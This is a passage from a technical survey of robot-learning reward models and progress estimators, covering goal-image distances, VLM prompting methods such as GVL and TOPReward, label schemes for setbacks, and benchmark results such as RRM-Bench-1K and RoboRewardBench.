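The second factor is the usual imitation term, the log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action a. With the invented drawer distances and τ = 0.1, the necessary retreat gets a weight of 0.86 and the final pull gets 1.42. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.22 and 33, so the retreat has less than a hundredth of the pull's weight. The team used τ = 0.1 for three tasks and τ = 1 for the drawer. A policy can probably still learn a detour with τ = 0.1, but τ = 1 could almost remove the detour from training if real distances varied as much as the invented ones.

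The table shows successes in ten rollouts per task:

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, unweighted | R3M, weighted | R3M, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Push bottle | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Place watermelon | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weighting raised VIP's total from 13 to 34 successes in 40 rollouts. That difference is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten rollouts per task. On three of the tasks, every recording was an expert demonstration, so the gain there can't have come from removing failures. The weights seem to have helped by emphasizing a few decisive moments, such as picking up the edge of the towel. Ma and colleagues also observed policies retrying after a miss, but only with the VIP weights.

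This weighting is milder than filtering because it keeps every recording and changes only how much each step within it counts. The drawer experiment comes closest to the filtering problem, because two thirds of its recordings were failures, but it measured only the resulting policy's performance. It therefore doesn't show how many of the failed steps received low weights. A failed attempt can earn high rewards for most of its length if the gripper moves smoothly towards the handle and then slips.

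VIP needed the large collection of human videos. When the team trained it from scratch on only the robot recordings for each task, the policies failed every time, and a safety check usually stopped the arm before it could damage itself. A couple of dozen short recordings were apparently too few for the encoder to learn a useful distance.

### Goals in words

VIP needs an image of the finished task, so a user can't specify the goal with a sentence such as "put the apple in the black pot". Ma, Liang and colleagues addressed this with LIV, which places images and sentences in the same embedding space. LIV keeps VIP's loss for image goals and adds a contrastive term, like the one used to train CLIP, that pulls the last frame of a video towards its written description and away from other descriptions.

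When a "video" only repeats its last frame, the VIP loss for language goals becomes the CLIP term, apart from constants. The team could therefore combine the two terms in equal parts without tuning their balance. They trained LIV on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of kitchen videos with about 90,000 annotated segments.

LIV's distances fell fairly steadily on unseen robot videos, though less smoothly for sentence goals than for image goals. When a planner used LIV as its reward, success depended heavily on further training. Without it, the planner solved 1.3% of tasks in FrankaKitchen and 29.7% in MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark. After fine-tuning on recordings from each environment, the rates rose to 20.0% and 55.2%. Checking that the distance falls on a successful video is evidently a much weaker test than having a planner search for actions that reduce it.

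### Value as a starting point for a robot's own learning

Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, learned values from the same human videos. Their system, V-PTR, uses the trained encoder as the starting point for a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. It doesn't use the values learned from video to score the robot.

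V-PTR trains in three phases. First, it learns from Ego4D video how likely and how soon one frame leads to another, given what the person is trying to reach. Next, it learns a Q-function and a policy from about 150,000 recorded steps of a robot in toy kitchens, which include actions and rewards. Finally, it adapts both to a new task using ten demonstrations. V-PTR learns its values by temporal-difference updates, which repeatedly adjust each frame's value towards the value of the next one. It also embeds the current frame and the goal differently, so its values, unlike VIP's distances, can differ when the two frames are swapped.

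On four pick-and-place tasks, V-PTR succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts. VIP's encoder with the same later training succeeded in 2, and R3M's encoder with behaviour cloning succeeded in none. When unfamiliar objects were added to the scene, V-PTR succeeded in 20 attempts and VIP in 4. In these scenes, the values the robot learned from VIP's encoder jumped up and down during successful attempts, while V-PTR's rose more smoothly.

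Bhateja and colleagues also tested VIP's original method, which uses distances as rewards to weight the demonstrations. It opened the microwave in 0 of 12 attempts and swept up the beans in 2 of 12, while V-PTR succeeded in 5 and 6 attempts, respectively. These results are hard to reconcile with the 34 successes in 40 attempts that VIP's developers reported. The robot, tasks and training data all differed, and in both papers the new method's developers ran the comparison. Still, VIP's strong result with a couple of dozen recordings per task doesn't seem to transfer easily to a new setup.

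### What replaced goal-image distances

VIP, LIV and V-PTR are no longer current methods for estimating progress. In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why embedding distances fell out of favor. The distances often lack a calibrated 0-to-1 scale, and they become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot's body changes. A goal image also can't express a task that ends where it began, such as opening a drawer and closing it again. VIP's distance is near zero before the robot has moved, so opening the drawer would count as moving away from the goal.

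The usual choice today is a progress estimator built on a vision-language model, which takes an instruction and one or more images. The instruction can specify which drawer to open and the order of the steps, and a video can show what has already happened.

Newer methods keep parts of the earlier approach. Liang and colleagues list several that train a small network on top of a frozen image encoder, so the score no longer has to be a plain distance. Yuheng still compares the current image with pictures of the task, but uses several frames from a demonstration, each labelled with a progress value. A vision-language model then judges where the current image belongs among them. The labels give the score a scale. For example, a half-open drawer can be 50% because someone has labelled it that way.

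## How do vision-language models estimate progress?

A vision-language model can often recognise a half-open drawer without any training on robot data, but turning that ability into a reliable progress score for every frame of a video is harder. Some researchers leave the model unchanged and work on the prompt. Others train it further, and their main choice is which number it should learn to predict for each frame.

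### Shuffling the frames

The obvious way to estimate progress is to give a vision-language model (VLM) a video and an instruction, and ask for the percentage completed at each frame. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that this tends to produce percentages that rise steadily, however badly the robot performs. They suggest that VLMs use the order of the frames as a cue because the videos they learn from have their frames in order. Steadily rising percentages are also good estimates for any smooth, successful video.

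Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this cue. It reduces a video to 30 frames, shuffles them and prompts a frozen model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write a whole-number percentage for each. The progress curve is these percentages put back into time order. Suppose the shuffled frames begin with an open drawer, then the arm at rest, then the gripper on the handle. Counting upwards would give a jagged curve, so the model has to use the images to produce a sensible one.

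GVL shuffles every frame of the video except the first. Without a fixed starting point, the shuffled frames of a drawer opening could also come from a video of a drawer closing. The prompt labels the first frame as 0% complete. As reproduced in *ROVER* (2025), the prompt also includes an instruction to give negative percentages for frames that show less progress than the first.

The model writes its percentages one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones, which makes them more consistent than if it were asked about each frame separately. Users can also add examples to the prompt by including shuffled videos labeled with the correct percentages. Ma and colleagues found that these examples could help even if they showed a different task, or a person instead of a robot.

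GVL needs the complete video, so it suits stored recordings better than live monitoring. It also needs a model that can output 30 sensible numbers in the right format.

### Reading a probability instead of a number

Open models did much worse than Gemini with GVL. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPReward* that these models often understand the video but are bad at expressing progress as a written number. Their prompt instead states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks the model whether this is true. The software then reads the probability that the model's next word is "True".

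RoboJev, the success detector described earlier, reads similar scores for a finished attempt. TOPReward repeats the question for longer and longer beginnings of the video:

rₜ = log P("True" | first t frames, instruction)

The logarithm matters because the probability stays near zero for most of the attempt, since a half-open drawer is clearly not finished. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. To get a curve from 0 to 100%, the team subtracts the lowest score in the video from each score and divides by the range. The table applies this method to two attempts with invented probabilities.

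| Part of video | Success: P("True") | Success: progress | Failure: P("True") | Failure: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| First half | 1% | 34% | 0.3% | 48% |
| First three quarters | 10% | 69% | 1% | 100% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

The failed attempt also reaches 100%, because the rescaling always turns the highest score in a video into 100%. The rescaled curve therefore can't show whether the task succeeded, so the team judges success by the raw score, which is much lower for the failure. The raw score is also the only one available while the robot is still moving, since the rescaling needs the highest and lowest scores of the whole video.

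TOPReward leaves out the chat template, the extra formatting that presents a text as a conversation, because including it can make the scores much worse. Google's interface for Gemini enforces this template, which may explain why TOPReward ordered frames less accurately than GVL on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward ordered them far more accurately than GVL.

Even a good TOPReward curve measures confidence that the task is finished, not the share of the work done. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that scores from frozen models often need rescaling, a threshold or further prompt changes before they can serve as rewards.

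### Using time as the label

The easiest way to label training data for a progress estimator is by elapsed time. In a successful video of length T, the frame at time t gets the label t/T, so the frame halfway through is labeled 50%. This assumes that the robot progresses at a steady rate and never undoes earlier progress.

Suppose an operator steers an arm through the task "put the cup on the shelf" in 20 seconds, with a pause and a slip along the way:

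| Time | Scene | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Arm at rest | 0% |
| 4 s | Gripper around the cup | 20% |
| 8 s | Gripper around the cup, after a pause | 40% |
| 10 s | Cup in the air | 50% |
| 12 s | Cup back on the table after slipping | 60% |
| 16 s | Gripper around the cup again | 80% |
| 20 s | Cup on the shelf | 100% |

The gripper is around the cup at 4, 8 and 16 seconds, but the labels are 20%, 40% and 80%. A model that minimises squared error and can't tell these moments apart will learn to predict the average label, about 47%. If the model also receives the earlier frames, it can tell the moments apart, but the easiest way to match the labels is to estimate how much time has passed. The label also goes up when the cup slips.

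In real demonstrations too, the same stage of a task can get very different time labels. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people steer a robot to fold a T-shirt, the label for a fully flattened shirt can range from 20% to 80%, because flattening takes much longer in some recordings than in others.

Time labels make even less sense for failures, since the last frame of a failed attempt would get 100%. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually leave failures out or label all of their frames 0%, which erases any partial progress. For Yuheng, they used frontier models to label successful, clumsy and failed executions against a written description of each task's milestones. Compared with training the same architecture on time labels, this roughly halved the error per frame on their own benchmark, which includes failed and interrupted attempts. That is fairly direct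 evidence that time labels cause part of the problem.

### Playing the video backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the time labels but creates artificial setbacks by playing a successful video up to some frame and then running it backwards for a while. If the reversal starts just after the gripper has grasped a cup, the robot appears to take hold of the cup and then let it go. The labels fall during the reversed part. In a 20-frame video that reverses at frame 12 and runs back for four frames, the labels rise to 60% and then drop to 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%.

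ReWiND's reward model R receives the frames so far and the instruction z. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first covers ordinary videos:

L_progress = Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

The first sum pulls each prediction towards its time label. The frames o′ come from an unrelated video, so the second sum pulls the score towards zero if the robot is doing something other than what z describes. The second loss covers a video that plays forward to frame i and then back by k frames:

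L_rewind = Σₜ₌₁…ᵢ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ₌₁…ₖ (R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T)²

ReWiND is smaller than a full VLM and trains only a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders. Its training data include about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus around 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. ReWiND marks only the first frame's position in the sequence, because a network given every frame's position could predict progress from position alone.

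A reversed grasp still differs from a real slip. In the reversed video, the gripper opens around a cup standing on the table, whereas a slipping cup may fall while the gripper is high in the air. Reversal can also produce physically impossible movements. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model will never encounter such movements in use, so its scores for them shouldn't matter. That seems right, but the model may still fail to recognise the slips that do occur.

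### Dividing the task into stages

SARM tackles the uneven speed of demonstrations. Annotators mark where each stage of a recording starts and ends. Chen and colleagues then calculate ᾱₖ, the average share of a recording's length that stage k takes up across the dataset. A frame in stage k gets the label:

yₜ = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτₜ

Pₖ₋₁ is the combined share of all earlier stages, and τₜ runs from 0 to 1 within the current stage. If picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening it 50% and folding it 40%, a fully flattened shirt is always labeled 60%, however long the flattening took. Within a stage, the label still rises with time, even during a pause in the middle of flattening. But it stays between 10% and 60% until the shirt is flat, which limits the error.

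SARM has two parts. The first predicts the current stage of the task from recent camera images and the robot's joint positions. The second uses that prediction to estimate how far the stage has advanced. If the first part picks the wrong stage, the progress score can jump sharply. SARM also needs people to define and mark the stages of each new task, which is a lot of work for a lab with hundreds of tasks.

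Chen and colleagues excluded recordings with serious mistakes, so SARM learned about falling progress mainly from reversed video, as ReWiND did. When trained without reversed video, SARM had about the same error on unseen clean demonstrations, but it correctly classified only 30 of 36 real rollouts instead of 35.

### Labels that fall at real mistakes

Operators often make mistakes and correct them, so ordinary recordings already contain setbacks. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use these in a method called ReTVL. Annotators mark only the moment when a correction starts, because the start of a mistake is harder to agree on. Frames far from these moments keep their time labels. Near them, the model learns that progress should be lower at the marked moment than shortly before or after it:

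L_pref = −E[w log σ((V⁺ − V⁻) / T_pref)]

V⁺ is the predicted progress for the frame that should score higher, and V⁻ is the predicted progress for the other frame. The function σ turns the scaled difference into a probability, and T_pref controls how sharply it does so. The weight w shrinks as the frame that should score higher gets further from the marked moment, because the ordering is less certain there. This loss doesn't specify how far progress should fall. Simply adding a penalty for retries to the usual time-based training worked poorly.

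In tests on four real-robot tasks, ReTVL scored frames before a mistake above frames at the retry about 74% of the time, compared with 9% for the general-purpose model Robometer. The comparison favours ReTVL because it had trained on 30 annotated recordings of each task. Time labels still affect the rest of ReTVL's progress curve, so a ten-second retry gives every later frame a higher label than it would have had without the retry.

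Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built explicit labels that fall and recover. Their model, REMORA, uses stages as SARM does, but annotators also mark where each error begins and ends. During an error of L frames, the label drops by β per frame:

β = min(α, v/L)

Here α is the rate at which the label was rising before the error, and v is the label when the error started. The second term stops the label from falling below zero. After the error, the label rises fast enough to reach its normal value at the end of the stage. Suppose progress should rise from 0 to 50% over a 100-frame stage, and an error lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. The label rises to 20%, falls to 10% during the error, and then rises one percentage point per frame, twice its original rate.

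The gradual decline in the labels is a convention, since a dropped bottle loses its progress at once, but the labels do fall at the right time. Wang and colleagues released 3,156 recordings of two tasks: handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. The bottle recordings contain 400 marked errors and the parcel recordings 18. Every recording ends in success, so the model learns about temporary setbacks but not about attempts that never recover.

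*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the VLM with a video world model, which learns how scenes change over time. The team argues that VLMs learn too much from still images and widely spaced frames to follow progress well. The team also had people label the frames of 800 imperfect executions. According to *Event2Reward* (2026), the team uses these labels to turn marked hesitations and retries into reference curves for testing.

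### When two moments look the same

Better labels don't help if the model can't identify the current stage of the task. When a robot moves several objects, the first and second grasps can look almost identical. REMORA therefore keeps a small memory for each camera and updates it with every frame, using a learned gate to control how much of the old memory to keep. This lets the model use information from much earlier frames without reprocessing the whole video.

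REMORA also changes how the model turns its output into a score. Many progress estimators predict a probability for each of several progress levels and report the weighted average of those levels. If the model assigns equal probability to 20% and 80%, the average is 50%, which matches neither grasp. REMORA instead finds the peaks in the probabilities and picks the one closest to its previous estimate. If the previous estimate was 75%, it reports 80%. The score can still fall when the peak near the previous estimate disappears. An early mistake could persist, because the rule favours the peak closest to it.

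### Scoring the change between two moments

Some models predict how much progress the robot made between two moments. VLAC, for example, learned to predict signed differences, with the time between two frames as the training signal. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate version in *Robo-Dopamine*. Their model receives the instruction, images of the start and the goal, and images of a "before" and an "after" state from several cameras. It predicts a signed step, which they call a hop.

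If Φ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, the hop from state p to state q is:

- H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (1 − Φ_p) if the robot advanced
- H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / Φ_p if it went backwards

A forward hop is the share of the remaining work that the robot completed, and a backward hop is the share of its earlier progress that it lost. From 60%, a hop of +0.5 leads to 80% and a hop of −0.5 leads to 30%. Applying successive hops always keeps progress between 0 and 100%, whereas adding ordinary differences can push it outside that range, for example if a model at 95% predicts another 10 points.

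The progress values for training come from keyframes that people marked in successful recordings. The team samples the same number of states between each pair of consecutive keyframes, so every segment counts equally, whether it is a brief grasp or a long movement. SARM, by contrast, gives slow stages more weight.

Small errors still build up over many hops, so Tan and colleagues average three estimates. The first adds up the hops from moment to moment, the second compares the current state directly with the start, and the third compares it with the goal. If the second and third disagree strongly, the scene is probably unfamiliar, and an optional check then keeps the score from changing much. This check wouldn't catch an error that both estimates share.

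The training set has 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulation and human video, including pairs in which nothing changed. The backward hops come from successful recordings, with the later state labeled "before" and the earlier one "after". As with reversed video, the weakness is that the model learns what undoing a task looks like but may not see a real drop. For a new task, the team fine-tunes the model on a single demonstration.

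### Comparing whole attempts

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on failed attempts without labelling their frames. Because it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt had made at each moment, the paper relies on the easier judgement that a successful attempt was better. The model, Robometer, is built on the 4-billion-parameter VLM Qwen3-VL-4B.

During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, each eight frames long so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. A special marker follows each frame of the first video, and another follows the second video. Small networks, called heads, turn the model's internal state at these markers into predictions. The progress and success heads score each frame of the first video, and the preference head predicts which video follows the instruction better. A frame's score can't depend on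 later frames, so the model can also run while a robot is working.

The total loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

L_pref = −log P(the better video is better)

L_prog = (1/T) Σₜ CE(yₜ, ŷₜ)

L_succ = weighted binary cross-entropy between the true and predicted success of each frame

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the right answer. For demonstrations, the progress target is again t/T. The team divides the scale into ten bins and spreads each target yₜ over the two nearest ones. The prediction ŷₜ gives a probability for each bin, and the final score is the average of the bin values weighted by these probabilities. The success target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all earlier ones. The weighting in the loss keeps the many zeros from dominating. Some operators kept recording after the task was done, so the team checked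 ten recordings from each source to find where the task usually ended.

The training set, RBM-1M, has more than a million executions from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. It combines collections such as Open X-Embodiment with simulated tasks, failed policy rollouts and datasets built for detecting failures. The team creates pairs for comparison in three ways:

- **Different outcomes:** two attempts at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure. The more successful one is the better video.
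- **Different tasks:** two videos with different instructions, only one of which the model receives. The video that doesn't match gets a progress target of zero.
- **Reversed video:** a normal clip and a version that runs backwards for part or all of its length, with falling progress labels.

The comparisons therefore need no new human labels. But the preference loss acts on a separate head, so it doesn't directly require failures to get lower progress scores than successes. Most natural failures have no progress labels and affect the progress head only through the parts of the model that the heads share. ReTVL's preference loss, by contrast, acts on the progress scores themselves. This difference may help explain why Robometer is much worse than ReTVL at detecting small mistakes within an otherwise successful attempt. Still, Liang and colleagues found that adding the comparisons made Robometer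 better at separating successful from poor attempts, even when it trained only on demonstrations.

### Predicting how many steps are left

A model can also count down to the end of the task. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM, PaLI, both to imitate demonstrations and to predict how many time steps remain until the goal:

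L = −E[log P(t′ − t | oₜ, g)]

Here oₜ is the current observation, g is the goal, and t′ is the time at which the recording reaches g. The model outputs a probability for each possible number of steps left, and d(o, g) is the expected number under these probabilities.

In the cup example, the gripper is around the cup at 4, 8 and 16 seconds, with 16, 12 and 4 seconds remaining. These labels disagree, as the t/T labels do, but their average of about 11 seconds estimates how long this operator takes to finish from that position, including pauses and slips. The average of the t/T labels also depends on how much time the operator had already spent, which is unrelated to the work left.

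The reward for a step is the drop in the expected number of steps:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

A robot that works at the demonstrators' usual pace earns about 1 per step, and one that stands still earns about 0. If a robot drops a peg and the estimated number of steps remaining jumps from 5 to 40, it gets −35. In one of the team's examples, the prediction spread over many possible step counts as soon as a part began to slip, even though the slip was barely visible and showed in only one camera view. VIP's reward has the same form but uses a distance between embeddings instead of time.

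Minus d is the value function of the demonstrators if each unfinished step costs 1 and later steps aren't discounted. Writing it as V, the reward splits into two parts:

r = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)]

The part in square brackets, called reward shaping, gives the robot earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The first part favours states from which the demonstrators could finish quickly. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this also keeps the robot close to situations the demonstrators handled well. They set γ to 0.9 for this stage of training.

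The same prediction is also used to detect success. An attempt counts as successful once d falls to a very small number of steps. The team found this much more reliable than training the model to give a separate yes-or-no answer. ReWiND did not use such a threshold because its scores covered different ranges on unfamiliar tasks, so a person signalled success instead. Remaining steps have a fixed unit, but a threshold still depends on accurate predictions near the end of the task.

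A model trained to predict the number of remaining steps may still miss small mistakes. In a successful recording, that number falls at every frame, even while the operator is making an error. The model can only learn that the error delays the task by comparing recordings. When Qin and colleagues tested a model with this kind of target, it scored frames before a mistake above frames at the retry only about 30% of the time.

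The countdown's training data also contains only attempts that eventually reach their goal. The model can learn from them that a dropped peg means a long delay, but if the peg rolls off the table and out of reach, no number of steps is correct.

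## How accurate are these models on real robot executions?

Researchers can test a detector or progress estimator by comparing its scores with human labels, training a policy on the scores, or letting a policy search for behaviour that wrongly scores well. Wan and colleagues found all three kinds of test in the literature. This section starts with label comparisons because they test the model itself, whereas a policy's success also depends on the learning algorithm and the robot.

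### A clock gets a perfect score

The usual test for progress estimators is value-order correlation (VOC). The model scores each frame of a successful attempt, and VOC is the correlation between these scores and the order of the frames:

VOC = correlation((v₁, …, v_T), (1, …, T))

Here v_t is the predicted progress at frame t. A VOC of 1 means the scores keep rising, and 0 means they have no overall trend. Some studies correlate the scores themselves, and others only their ranks. Either way, the only human label the test needs is that the attempt succeeded, which probably explains its popularity.

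VOC penalises a model for correctly lowering its progress estimate after a setback. Suppose five frames show a robot picking up a cup, dropping it, picking it up again and putting it on a shelf. True progress might be 0%, 40%, 10%, 50% and 100%. An estimator that predicts exactly these values gets a rank correlation of 0.9 because its second and third scores are out of order, while one that ignores the images and reports elapsed time gets 1.

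Liang and colleagues included such a clock as a control in their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any model's. But it gave every attempt the same final score and never predicted a setback, so it was useless for choosing between attempts or finding mistakes.

A low VOC is still a warning sign, since progress mostly rises in a successful video, but a high VOC is much weaker evidence that a model is accurate. Among 18 specialised models, the rank correlation between VOC and the ability to detect setbacks was only 0.38. In 52 of the 153 pairs of models, the one with the higher VOC was worse at detecting setbacks.

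### What RRM-Bench-1K contains

Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K in November 2026. Its 1,117 videos cover 52 tasks on three single-arm and two dual-arm robots. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots, so the failures happened during policy runs and were not staged or made by editing successful videos.

There are far fewer than 1,117 separate attempts, because many videos show the same attempt from another camera, and some pair it with a narrower instruction, such as one that names a single object. The team describes 73 attempts as more than a third of the total, so the total is below 220.

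Annotators marked the moments when the robot completed part of a task, failed at it or undid it. Models proposed many of these marks, and the annotators checked them against the video. A program then turned the marks into a progress score that falls when the robot undoes part of the task.

The team's four "contrast suites" are groups of videos that separate real progress from things that usually accompany it. In the first suite, the robot makes the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping a table without removing the stain. In the second, it handles objects competently but breaks a condition of the instruction, such as which basket to use. The third includes attempts in which the robot achieves something and then loses it. In the fourth, the camera misses what a viewer would need to judge the task.

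The study tested 27 models. Nineteen were specialised for robots, including RoboReward, Robometer and several versions of Robo-Dopamine. Seven were general-purpose VLMs, and the remaining one, Jev 1.14, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers.

### Judging whole attempts

The best models were fairly good at judging how complete an attempt was when it ended. The test used 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI, gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of cases. Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, each did so in 75% of cases. A random choice would be right 44% of the time.

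TOPReward managed only 38%, but this is probably unfair to the method, because the benchmark used its rescaled curve instead of the raw score.

Liang and colleagues also ranked all attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. The table shows how many of these the robot had fully completed, along with results on setbacks, where the labeled progress falls.

| Model | VOC | Completed attempts in top tenth | Real falls caught | Predicted falls that were real |
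|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 47% (chance) | 0% | None predicted |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 90% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 100% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 93% | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 40% | 29% | 12% |

When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice as many completed attempts as a random selection. This is encouraging for anyone who needs only a few good recordings from a large set. It is weaker evidence for a lab that wants to keep most of its data, because a model can identify the clearest successes and still misjudge the attempts in the middle. The top tenth also can't contain many attempts, so one or two errors would noticeably change this ratio.

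Some models often scored failed attempts as high as successful ones. Among 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, Flora-Rewarder gave only one a score that reached the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol did this for two and Robometer for three. VLAC-Cut, a specialised model that was relatively good at detecting falls, did it for 17.

### Noticing setbacks

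The models were much worse at judging progress from moment to moment. The team compared scores one second apart, using the 17,381 steps in which the progress label changed. Progress rose in 90% of these steps, so a model that always predicts a rise is right 90% of the time. Even on a measure that weights rises and falls equally, always predicting a rise beat half of the specialised models.

RoboReward was among the best models at picking out completed attempts but caught only 4% of falls, which isn't surprising for a model trained to grade finished attempts. To get a progress curve from it, Liang and colleagues had it grade 16 successively longer beginnings of each video, and its grade stayed the same at 73% of the steps. A lab could reasonably use RoboReward to sort recordings, but not to find the moment when something went wrong.

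The scores of most other specialised models, by contrast, fluctuated. The median model predicted that progress was falling at a quarter of the steps where it was rising. Only 12% of the falls VLAC-8B predicted were real, hardly better than chance, since progress fell at 10% of all steps.

The accuracy of the general-purpose VLMs depended heavily on the prompt, so a reported accuracy applies to a particular model and prompt. When GPT-6.1 Sol received all the frames of a video in order, it rarely predicted a fall but was usually right when it did, and it caught 24% of falls. When it received only two neighbouring frames and had to say which was closer to completion, it caught 36% of falls, but only a third of the falls it predicted were real.

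Some of the missed falls may be less serious than they look. About half of them mark the end of a failed attempt, such as a missed grasp. The labels add temporary credit during an attempt and remove it if the attempt fails, so a model that never added this credit would have none to remove. Another 41% follow a drop or a failed release, which are more clearly setbacks. In sequence mode, the VLMs caught 12% to 39% of these.

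Placements in the wrong location were even harder to detect. The benchmark has 54 falls in progress from these errors, and the VLMs detected at most 6% of them when given the whole sequence. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5 rises to full progress. When given pairs of frames, the VLMs detected between 4% and 35%, but those that detected more also predicted more falls at other steps. The VLMs were at most four percentage points more likely to predict a fall after a wrong placement than at other steps. Robometer was 19 points more likely, but no specialised model detected more than half of these errors.

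A dropped object looks like a mistake in any task, but a model needs the instruction to recognize that a gently released bowl is in the wrong place. Some models seem to make little use of the instruction. In one test, the robot had completed a narrower instruction but not the full task, so the narrower instruction should have received the higher score. The VLMs scored it higher in 68% to 90% of cases, but the Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%.

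The loss of a completed result was easier to detect. In one attempt, the robot put books on a shelf and then knocked the shelf over. The team plotted the scores of nine models for this attempt. Five models' scores fell almost to zero, while two models' scores ended higher than before the accident. Across the benchmark, Robometer detected 55% of such losses and RoboReward detected none. But these figures are based on 66 losses in seven attempts, so they could easily change with more data.

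For 17 of the 27 models, scores also correlated more closely with elapsed time than with real progress in most of the 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. The typical difference between the two correlations was small, so the scores didn't simply measure elapsed time.

### When the camera misses the outcome

About a third of the videos show only part of what a viewer needs to judge the task, and 28 show too little to judge it. Liang and colleagues compared 347 of these poor views with a better view of the same attempt. With the poor view, 24 of 26 models were worse at telling rises in progress from falls. In one successful attempt, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer and did not show the placement.

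A low score on wrist-camera video is reasonable given the images, but someone filtering data can't distinguish it from a low score for a real failure. A better output would be "can't tell", which none of the tested interfaces offered. When comparing pairs of frames from 22 videos with no evidence of the task, six of the seven VLMs predicted progress at 55% to 99% of the steps.

This result is partly due to the prompt for pairs, which allowed only "better" or "worse" as an answer. When the same VLMs scored the whole sequence, their curves for these 22 videos were nearly flat, which seems like the right response to a view that shows nothing. The benchmark counted the flat curves as errors because the robot was making progress out of sight. So the study doesn't rule out that the underlying VLMs could abstain if the prompt allowed it. The specialised models return a number for every query, so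 they would need a new output or more training to abstain.

Extra cameras help if the model can combine them. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments using three cameras instead of one, its score increased from 0.64 to 0.73 on the measure that weights rises and falls equally. All four Robo-Dopamine models also improved, partly because they are built to take three views and the single-camera test had given them the same image three times. Even with several cameras, switching only the main camera, the view that came first, changed the models' predictions more often than running the same input twice did.

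### Grades from 1 to 5

Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench to test the kind of grade that RoboReward produces. It has 2,831 videos from 23 datasets, and they tested 22 models on it. The measure is the mean absolute error, or the average distance between the predicted grade r̂ and the correct grade r:

MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table gives results for some of the models.

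| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The larger RoboReward model came first overall, 0.23 grades ahead of Qwen3-VL, the model it started from. Its lead was only 0.08 grades on RoboArena, where the failures are natural instead of artificial. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the videos but counts for only 1/23 of the overall score, which weights all 23 datasets equally. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well models recognise artificial failures.

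GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its accuracy, because it was the VLM that screened the artificial examples, and those that remained are likely to suit its judgment. On RoboArena it ranks fifth, behind Qwen3-VL and an older 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the general-purpose models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from the ranking how current ones would do.

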